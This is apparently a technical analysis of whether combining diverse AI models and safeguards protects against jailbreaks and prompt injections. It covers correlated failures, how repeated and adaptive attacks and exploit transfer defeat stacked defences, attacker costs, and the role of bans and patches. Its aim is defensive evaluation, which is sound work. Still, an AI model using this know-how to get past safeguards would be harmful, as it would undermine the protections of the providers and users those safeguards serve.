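The researchers then attacked all seven safeguards together and succeeded on about 2% of behaviours. The guard model alone had let through 3%, so there was too little left to measure what the other six added. Without the guard model, the other six together let through 57.3%. All six separate searches had succeeded on the same 47.3% of behaviours, so that was the rate expected for the combination. The strongest of the six had let through 64.7% by itself, so combining them lowered the rate by 7.4 percentage points instead of the expected 17.4.

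Alotaibi and Ahmed attribute the shortfall to interactions between the safeguards, but luck in the searches could also be a cause. The prediction counts a behaviour as protected if any of the six searches failed, even if that search was merely unlucky. On the undefended model, one run succeeds on 74% of behaviours, but two runs both succeed on only about 67%, a drop of seven points with no safeguard present. When the researchers assembled four pairs of safeguards, the success rates exceeded the predictions by seven to nine points, about what luck alone would produce. With six searches, there are more chances for one to fail. Testers could measure this effect by running the attack six times on the undefended model and counting the behaviours obtained every time.

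Combining the safeguards also made the system refuse more harmless requests than the separate results suggested. When the researchers tested the seven safeguards separately, 60 of 100 harmless prompts were refused by at least one of them. The combined system refused 83, and the undefended Vicuna refused 8. This test involved no random search and the rates were the same in all three runs, so it is better evidence that the safeguards interact.

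### When almost nothing succeeds

The comparison between pairs and repeated runs was inconclusive on Llama 2, where the attack succeeded on only about 15% of behaviours without safeguards. After two runs, Alotaibi and Ahmed had a single correlation between runs, 0.504. No pair of safeguards exceeded it, which seemed to confirm what they had found on Vicuna. The third run added correlations of 0.237 and 0.171, which lowered the average to 0.304, and eight of the 21 pairs were then above it. Variation between runs could explain the results for every pair.

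| | Vicuna, evolutionary search | Vicuna, attacker model | Llama 2, evolutionary search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success on the undefended model | 74% | 22% | 15% |
| Correlation between runs, average | 0.620 | 0.296 | 0.304 |
| Correlation between runs, range | 0.564–0.658 | 0.178–0.402 | 0.171–0.504 |
| Share of association removed by difficulty | 71% | 48% | 34% |

Correlations between models are hard to interpret when attacks rarely succeed. Suppose two models each fail on two of 100 behaviours. If they fail on the same two, the correlation is 1. If they share one failure, it is 0.49, and if they share none, it is −0.02. A single lucky attempt or judging error can therefore change the correlation by about 0.5. The guard model on Llama 2, which let through about 1% of attacks, showed similar instability. The correlations between its own repeated runs were −0.014, −0.010 and 0.704.

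Attack success rates near 100% cause the same problems as rates near zero, and the correlation is undefined if one model never fails. The strong models that firms most want to rely on are therefore the hardest to test for shared weaknesses. It can help to apply a larger attack budget equally to every model, or to count successes per behaviour instead of per attempt. In the 2026 injection competition, attempts on Claude Opus 4.5 rarely succeeded, but participants still elicited about a third of the behaviours, which is enough variation to compare with another model. If successes are still too rare, testers should leave out the correlation and report the number of joint failures and the number of behaviours they tried.

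### Applying the same controls to separate models

The methods from this experiment apply to models from different companies with some changes, but the numbers do not, mainly because all seven safeguards surrounded the same chat model. Vicuna and Llama 2 are also 2023 models with only seven billion parameters each, and the experiment covered single prompts, not conversations or injected instructions.

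Testers should run the attack several times on each model, with a different random seed each time. In an earlier version of their work, Alotaibi and Ahmed used the same random numbers for different safeguards, so the searches against two safeguards that did nothing were identical. Three runs on a model give three correlations between pairs of runs, which show how closely any two lists of failures could be expected to match. Suppose two runs on model A correlate at 0.6, as do two runs on model B, and runs on A and B correlate at 0.5. The two models then agree almost as well as two runs on the same model do, but a tester who compared 0.5 with 1 would conclude that the models differ a lot.

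The standard correction divides the correlation between the models by the square root of the product of the correlations within them. Here that gives 0.5/√(0.6 × 0.6), or 0.83. The correction is unreliable when the runs are few or noisy. In Alotaibi and Ahmed's main experiment, it gave impossible values above 1 for eight of the 21 pairs.

Separate chat models have no undefended version to use as a reference, but testers have two substitutes. They can send each request without an attack to find the ones a model answers anyway. They can also run the same attack on a group of other models to find which requests are easy in general. This group should exclude the two models being compared, because their joint failures would make the requests look easy and hide any weakness the two models share.

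Results from the group can also be used to fit a difficulty model. Item response theory, which examiners developed to analyse test questions, provides one. *Efficient Safety Benchmarking via Item Response Theory* (2026) applies it to safety tests with the formula

P(model *m* responds safely to request *j*) = σ(*a*_j(*s*_m − *b*_j)), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

Here *s*_m is how safe the model is overall, *b*_j is how safe a model must be to have an even chance of resisting the request, and *a*_j is how sharply the request separates safer models from less safe ones. Testers can estimate *a*_j and *b*_j from the other models, then estimate *s* for A and B from how often each fails. The formula then gives each model's probability of failing on each request. Testers multiply the two models' probabilities for each request and add up the products to get the number of joint failures to expect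 from difficulty alone. If that total is 18, observing 19 joint failures gives no sign of a weakness specific to this pair, but observing 30 suggests there may be one.

The difficulty model may also be at fault. *Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) finds that one safety score is not enough to describe a model. Three factors, which the paper calls refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explain 77% of the variation in models' abilities. Two models that are both strict about refusing but weak on contextual harm would fail together more often than a single score predicts. Testers would want to know about this broad similarity, but it is not a specific flaw.

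When Alotaibi and Ahmed sent their automatic judge the same prompt twice, its verdict on whether an attack had succeeded changed 4.7% of the time. They therefore took the majority of five verdicts and gave identical responses the same label, so that safeguards would not appear to differ when they returned the same text. The judge also declined to assess 240 of 8,003 responses, most of them to successful attacks. Counting these as failed attacks would have lowered most success rates by seven to nine points. To check the judge, one of the researchers labelled 618 responses by hand without seeing its verdicts. For 538 of these, the judge's verdicts had been inconsistent or missing. The other 80 were a random sample of responses on which all five verdicts agreed. With the hand labels, the correlation between undefended runs fell from 0.620 to 0.594, and no pair of safeguards without the guard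 model had a higher correlation. The main result therefore held, although a single labeller who is also an author is not an ideal reference.

### Evidence across models

Chang and colleagues applied several of these controls to their 150 small models. Some of their prompts combined 300 harmful requests with 91 attack templates, so they could estimate how strong each template was and how hard it was to get models to comply with each request, then subtract both effects. Before the subtraction, the correlation between two models built on the same pretraining run was 0.210 higher than the correlation between two models pretrained separately on the same data. Afterwards, it was 0.525 higher. Since a correlation cannot exceed 1, the correlation between separately pretrained models was then at most about 0.475. Much of their apparent similarity had come from templates and requests that were easy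 or hard for all the models.

The remainder was specific to each pretraining run. Success rates on 50 random prompts identified a model's pretraining run from 75 candidates 98% of the time, which would be impossible if the models differed only in overall strength. Human labels on responses from four models also supported the main finding. Models from the same run were more alike than models from different runs by 0.203 with the judge's labels and 0.156 with human labels, so the judge's errors may have exaggerated the difference but did not create it. All the models belong to one family, so the experiment does not show how much is explained by difficulty for large models from rival companies.

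*Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (Tieman and Markou, 2026) compares 38 models on ten ordinary benchmarks, without any attacks. It counts how often two models give the same wrong answer and compares this with a baseline that uses the other 36 models to estimate how strongly each question attracts a particular wrong answer. The baseline calculates the chance that both models are wrong from their overall error rates, so it does not fully remove the effect of question difficulty. But the paper compares pairs of models on the same questions, and a question that is hard for every model raises the count for every pair.

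They then tested whether pairs that write differently make different mistakes. They measured how differently two models write by how much better a compression program could shrink their responses to 100 unrelated prompts together than separately. Pairs whose responses had less structure in common gave the same wrong answer less often on all ten benchmarks, after adjusting for accuracy and for similarity in meaning. The effect was modest, with an average correlation of −0.216. Kim and colleagues also found a small effect of sharing a developer. When two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer about two percentage points more often if they came from the same company, compared with a typical rate of 60%. So some pairs of models share more mistakes than others, and question difficulty doesn't fully explain this, at least for ordinary questions. Finding out whether the same pairs also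 share more exploits would require a test with attacks.

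## Calculating how much protection diversity gives

Even if several models share no weakness, combining them may give a firm very little protection. The amount depends on whether one input has to break every model and on how many attempts the attacker can make.

### Three models and 200 attempts

Suppose three models each fail on 1% of attack attempts, independently of one another. The probability that 200 attempts on one model all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or 0.13, so the probability that at least one succeeds is 0.87. If the attacker can target the models separately and makes 200 attempts on each, the probability of succeeding against all three is 0.87³, or 0.65.

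If one input must fool all three models, each input works with probability 0.01³, or one in a million. The chance that at least one of 200 inputs works is then 0.0002, less than 1/3,000 of the chance with separate attacks.

Now suppose the failures are correlated, and an input that fools the first model fools each of the others half the time. Each input fools all three with probability 0.01 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.0025, and the chance that at least one of 200 inputs does so is 0.39. Finally, if the models fail independently and the attacker needs to break only one, the attack fails only if all 600 attempts fail, so the chance of success is 0.998.

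| Attempts on each model | All three, attacked separately | All three with one input, independent failures | All three with one input, 50% transfer | Any one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000001 | 0.000001 | 0.0025 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.0009 | 0.00001 | 0.025 | 0.26 |
| 50 | 0.06 | 0.00005 | 0.12 | 0.78 |
| 200 | 0.65 | 0.0002 | 0.39 | 0.998 |
| 500 | 0.98 | 0.0005 | 0.71 | Above 0.999 |

With one attempt on each model, separate attacks defeat all three one time in a million, which is the protection people expect from three independent models. With 500 attempts on each, they defeat all three 98% of the time. The failures are independent in both cases, but repeated search raises each model's probability of failure close to 1, so the product of the three probabilities is also close to 1.

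Each added model gives only a little more protection when an attacker can attack the models separately. If each model fails on 1% of attempts and the attacker gets 200 attempts on each, a firm would need 33 independent models to push the attacker's chance of breaking them all below 1%. If the failure rate were 0.1%, three models would reduce that chance to 0.6%. When the attacker needs a single input that breaks every model, each additional independent model with a 1% failure rate makes success 100 times less likely.

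### Adding up the cost of an attack

If each attempt has a 1% chance of breaking a model, breaking it takes 100 attempts on average. Breaking three such models separately takes about 300 attempts, and each further model adds 100. If the models fail independently, finding one input that breaks all three takes a million attempts on average, and each further model multiplies that number by 100.

The figure of 0.65 is for an attacker who makes at most 200 attempts on each model, even if one model broke on the third attempt and another is still unbroken. An attacker who can move the unused attempts to the remaining models will break all three with probability 0.94. If the attacker has only 200 attempts in total, the probability of breaking all three is 0.32, compared with 0.87 for breaking a single model.

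The attacker needs even fewer attempts if an exploit transfers. If the exploit found on model A always works on B and C, the attacker needs one search and two replays, or about 102 attempts. If it has a 50% chance of working on each, and the attacker starts a new search wherever it fails, the average is 202 attempts.

Let *r* be the effort of replaying the exploit on B, *S* the effort of a fresh search there, and *t* the chance that the exploit transfers. Trying the replay first takes *r* + (1 − *t*)*S* on average, so it saves effort whenever *r* is less than *tS*. If a replay takes one attempt and a search takes 100, trying the replay first saves effort at any transfer rate above 1%.

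The cost of a search also varies greatly between models, and the strongest model accounts for most of the total. By the estimates in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, adding Grok 4.5 to a panel that already contains Claude Fable 5 would add $58 to a bill of more than $14,000. An attacker who needs to break only one of the two models would pay just $58.

### How success grows with the number of attempts

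Real attacks succeed more easily on some behaviours than on others, so a constant 1% failure rate is a simplification. Suppose that attempts on 10% of behaviours succeed 10% of the time, and attempts on the rest never succeed. The average is still 1% per attempt, but 200 attempts now break a model on only 10% of behaviours, instead of the 87% expected at a constant rate. If the same behaviours are easy on all three models, separate attacks break all three on 10% of behaviours. If each model has its own easy behaviours, chosen independently, they break all three on only 0.1%.

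Recent measurements show this unevenness, including several that Anthropic published in its September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1. For the coding tests, Gray Swan trained an automated attacker against earlier Claude models on 40 scenarios, then ran it on newer models with 200 attempts per scenario. The table also includes the results for Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.6 that The Decoder and VentureBeat reported. The last column shows the results expected if the success rate were constant.

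| Target and test | Success per attempt | Attempts | Success at least once | Constant-rate prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, strong injections | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, graphical interface | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5, coding | 0.3% | 200 | 7 of 40 scenarios | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5, coding | 2.68% | 200 | 27 of 40 scenarios | 40 of 40 |
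| Claude Fable 5.1, coding | 9.26% | 200 | 31 of 40 scenarios | 40 of 40 |

The constant-rate formula overstates the danger to every model here, because some scenarios withstood every attempt. But repeated attempts still helped the attacker. If Opus 5 and Fable 5.1 failed independently, one attempt on each would break both only 0.25% of the time. With 200 attempts per scenario, the attacker broke one model on 27 of the 40 scenarios and the other on 31, so it must have broken both on at least 18 (27 + 31 − 40). The two models come from one company, so they are not a diverse pair, but the same minimum would hold for any two models with these totals.

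An added safeguard also helps less against an attacker who keeps trying. Anthropic tested the same models with probes, which check incoming material for injected instructions. The probes cut the attack success rate per attempt on Fable 5.1 by 78%, from 9.26% to 2.05%, but cut the number of scenarios broken by only 42%, from 31 to 18.

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, provide a way to predict success at large budgets from small ones. They give each behaviour its own success rate per attempt, and assume that these rates follow a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for numbers between 0 and 1. If testers have measured success after *n* attempts, the predicted success after a larger number *N* is

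success(*N*) ≈ 1 − (1 − success(*n*)) × (*n*/*N*)^α.

The exponent α is small when many behaviours are very hard to obtain. Using 100 attempts per behaviour, this method predicted the success rate after 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for a simple baseline.

For example, let α be 0.3 and suppose that 100 attempts break a model on 60% of behaviours. Each tenfold increase in the budget then halves the share that holds out, so 1,000 attempts break the model on about 80% of behaviours and 10,000 on about 90%. The advantage of having three such models shrinks as the budget grows:

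| Attempts on each model | One model | Three models, independent across behaviours | Three models, same behaviours hold out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 60% | 22% | 60% |
| 1,000 | 80% | 51% | 80% |
| 10,000 | 90% | 73% | 90% |

Comparing results after only one attempt can even give the wrong ranking. Feng and colleagues ran two attack methods against GPT-4.1-mini, and the one that did worse on the first attempt had overtaken the other by the 15th. A firm that compares models using single attempts may likewise pick the model that a persistent attacker would break sooner.

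In *Escaping Alignment*, Biroli (2026) disputes the fixed exponent. In experiments on five open models with three to nine billion parameters, the exponent rose with the number of attempts. Biroli's alternative assumes that very resistant prompts are rarer than a beta distribution implies, and its predictions from at most 100 attempts remained accurate at 10,000. If this also holds for larger models, a power law fitted to a small test will understate what a very persistent attacker can achieve.

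Both calculations require attempts that differ. Sending one prompt 200 times to a model that always gives the same answer is equivalent to one attempt. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) recommends counting the distinct responses for each behaviour and dividing by the number of attempts. In its main experiments, the median ratio was between 0.97 and 1.00, so almost every attempt drew a new response.

### Attackers who learn

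Neither formula covers attacks such as PAIR, which use the target's answers to write the next prompt. The benefit of learning from those answers can end early. AI4I (2026), an Italian research institute, tested Claude Fable 5 and Claude Opus 4.8 and found that successful adaptive attacks usually worked within one or two rewrites, and that further rewrites helped little. Fixed templates worked at most 0.2% of the time over roughly 50,000 attempts on each model. Against these models, adapting to refusals helped attackers more than making many attempts with fixed templates.

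People searching together can keep finding new exploits for longer. In the 2026 injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successful attacks on each model grew roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. The count included repeated successes on the same behaviour, so it doesn't show that the share of behaviours broken grew at a steady rate. For several models, the count climbed more steeply after thousands of attempts. The sharpest rises, on Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1, coincided with the discovery of templates that worked widely.

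An attacker who has found a good approach on model A will start the search on model B with an advantage, so adding the effort of two separate searches overstates the effort needed to break both. The actual effort falls somewhere between two full searches and one search plus a replay of the exploit. Measuring it requires an attacker who carries lessons from one model to the next.

### Effort instead of operating time

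Littlewood, Brocklehurst and colleagues (1993), in *Towards Operational Measures of Computer Security*, proposed measuring a system's security by the effort needed to breach it, which includes the attacker's money, time, skill and experience. They argued that for deliberate attacks, effort should replace the time to failure used in reliability engineering, because a system that nobody attacks can run indefinitely without a breach. A system's security is then the probability that it withstands an attack of a given effort.

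The 0.87 in the three-model example is one point on such a curve, with attempts as the unit of effort. To turn it into a yearly risk, a firm also has to estimate how much effort attackers will spend each year. The 1993 paper treats that estimate separately because it depends on who the attackers are and what they want. Tripling the effort needed to break a system may deter a casual attacker but not a government.

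The paper also counts effort that an attacker spends on a system other than the one under attack. This matters for diversity because such effort may help against every model in a set. If an attack method costs *D* to develop and *S* to run against each model, using it to break three models costs *D* + 3*S*. If development takes $50,000 of expert time and each run costs $300, breaking one model costs $50,300 and breaking three costs $50,900, an increase of 1.2% for three times as many models.

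Littlewood and Strigini discuss how attackers undermine redundancy. An attacker who has disabled one server can use the same tools against the next. Alotaibi and Ahmed, summarising that work, describe the adversary as the common cause of the failures.

Extra servers can make a system less secure if corrupting one of them can subvert the rest, because each gives the attacker another way in. The same danger arises for AI agents that trust one another's messages.

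Littlewood and Strigini do not dismiss diversity. They distinguish simply keeping systems apart from "tailored" diversity, in which designers choose each defence to be strong where the others are weak. As an invented example, suppose there are two types of attack. Model A fails on 40% of the first type and 2% of the second, and model B has the opposite pattern. If the types are equally common, each model fails on 21% of inputs. Both can fail on at most 2% of inputs, because the stronger model fails on only 2% of each type, whereas they would both fail on 4.4% if their failures were independent. The 2% limit doesn't assume independence, and it holds even if the attacker uses only one type.

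However, this limit applies only to a single input. If 2% of inputs defeated both models, an attacker who could send 200 different inputs would defeat the pair 98% of the time.

### When the attacker cannot search again

The case against relying on diversity is strongest when an attacker can keep trying on every model. Anthropic notes that real attackers usually don't know the exact deployment they are targeting, and that repeated attempts make detection more likely. Four conditions can prevent a fresh search or make it too risky:

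- **No feedback:** someone who hides an instruction in an email may never see what the recipient's agent did with it, and so can't improve the next attempt.
- **Few attempts:** the agent may read the email once, or the product may allow only a few requests.
- **Detection and bans:** a run of strange prompts may lead the provider to close the account.
- **Patches:** a provider may fix one model's weakness while the attacker is still searching for another's.

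Bans show how much these limits can change the arithmetic. Let each attempt succeed with probability *p*, and let each failed attempt lead to a permanent ban with probability *d*. An attacker who continues until one or the other happens succeeds with probability

*p* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*d*).

With *p* = 1% and no bans, a patient attacker will eventually succeed, and having to break three models instead of one barely slows them. With *d* = 5%, the attacker has a 17% chance of breaking one model. If they must break three models separately and each provider bans independently, the chance falls to 0.5%, a reduction by a factor of 35. This assumes that a banned attacker can't return under another name, which providers may find hard to enforce.

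Under these conditions, transfer from a substitute model matters more than rerunning the search. Suppose the attacker prepares exploits on a substitute model and each has an independent 50% chance of working on its target. Trying one exploit on each of the three models then breaks all of them 12.5% of the time, about 26 times as often as searching under the threat of a ban. If each exploit has only a 5% chance of transferring, all three work about once in 8,000 tries, and a fresh search works better despite the bans.

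Patches matter most when several exploits have to work at the same time, as on a panel. Littlewood and Strigini point out that once attackers know of a hole, they may use it intensively until someone fixes it. But an attacker who needs three exploits has a reason to keep the first two unused until the third is ready. Patching will stop this attacker only if the provider notices the search for exploits or updates the model for another reason.

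Keeping an agent private may not stop attackers from getting feedback on their exploits. If the agent runs on a commercial model, an attacker can often buy access to the same model and practise there. The exploit then only has to work with a different system prompt and different tools. Earlier models from the same developer can also serve as substitutes. In Anthropic's browser tests, attacks written against Claude Opus 4.7 still succeeded on more recent Claude models when extra safeguards were off. The relevant transfer rate is therefore the one from the best substitute an attacker can obtain, which may be much higher than the rate from an unrelated open model.

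Attackers limited to prepared exploits can still be at a serious disadvantage. Gray Swan chose its collection of 1,804 injections partly because they transferred well between models. In coding scenarios, an attacker who could try 15 of them on Fable 5.1 succeeded 0.3% of the time. The trained attacker in the other coding test succeeded on 9.26% of single attempts. It had practised on the scenarios in that test, and the two tests used different scenarios, so the gap doesn't cleanly measure how much fresh search adds. But a firm that saw only the 0.3% figure would badly underestimate how vulnerable the model is to an attacker who can prepare for it.

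### Cost, delay and spread

Even when an attacker will eventually break every model, a diverse set can make the attack take longer. Three searches of 100 attempts each give the firm three times as many chances to notice the attack as one search does. This helps only if someone is monitoring the attempts and an alarm on one model leads the firm to protect the others. If three providers each see a third of the attack and do not share what they see, the attacker may look unremarkable to all of them.

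Diversity can also limit how many systems one input compromises. Littlewood and Strigini cite internet worms, which spread widely because so many computers ran the same software. Anthropic describes a similar risk for agents, where an attacker can send one malicious email to a thousand inboxes and the same text may work on every agent that reads it.

Suppose 1,000 agents all run on one model, and an exploit built for that model works half the time. One email then compromises about 500 of them. If the agents are divided equally among four models and the exploit transfers to the other three 5% of the time, it compromises about 160. To reach more of the agents on those three models, the attacker has to search for an exploit for each model, then either send new emails or combine several exploits in one email. Meanwhile, the first victims may raise the alarm.

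The benefit of diversity depends on how often exploits transfer between models. In the injection competition, exploits that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on each of the other models at least 44% of the time. At that rate, an exploit built for one of the four models would compromise at least 455 of the 1,000 agents, nearly as many as if they all ran on the same model.
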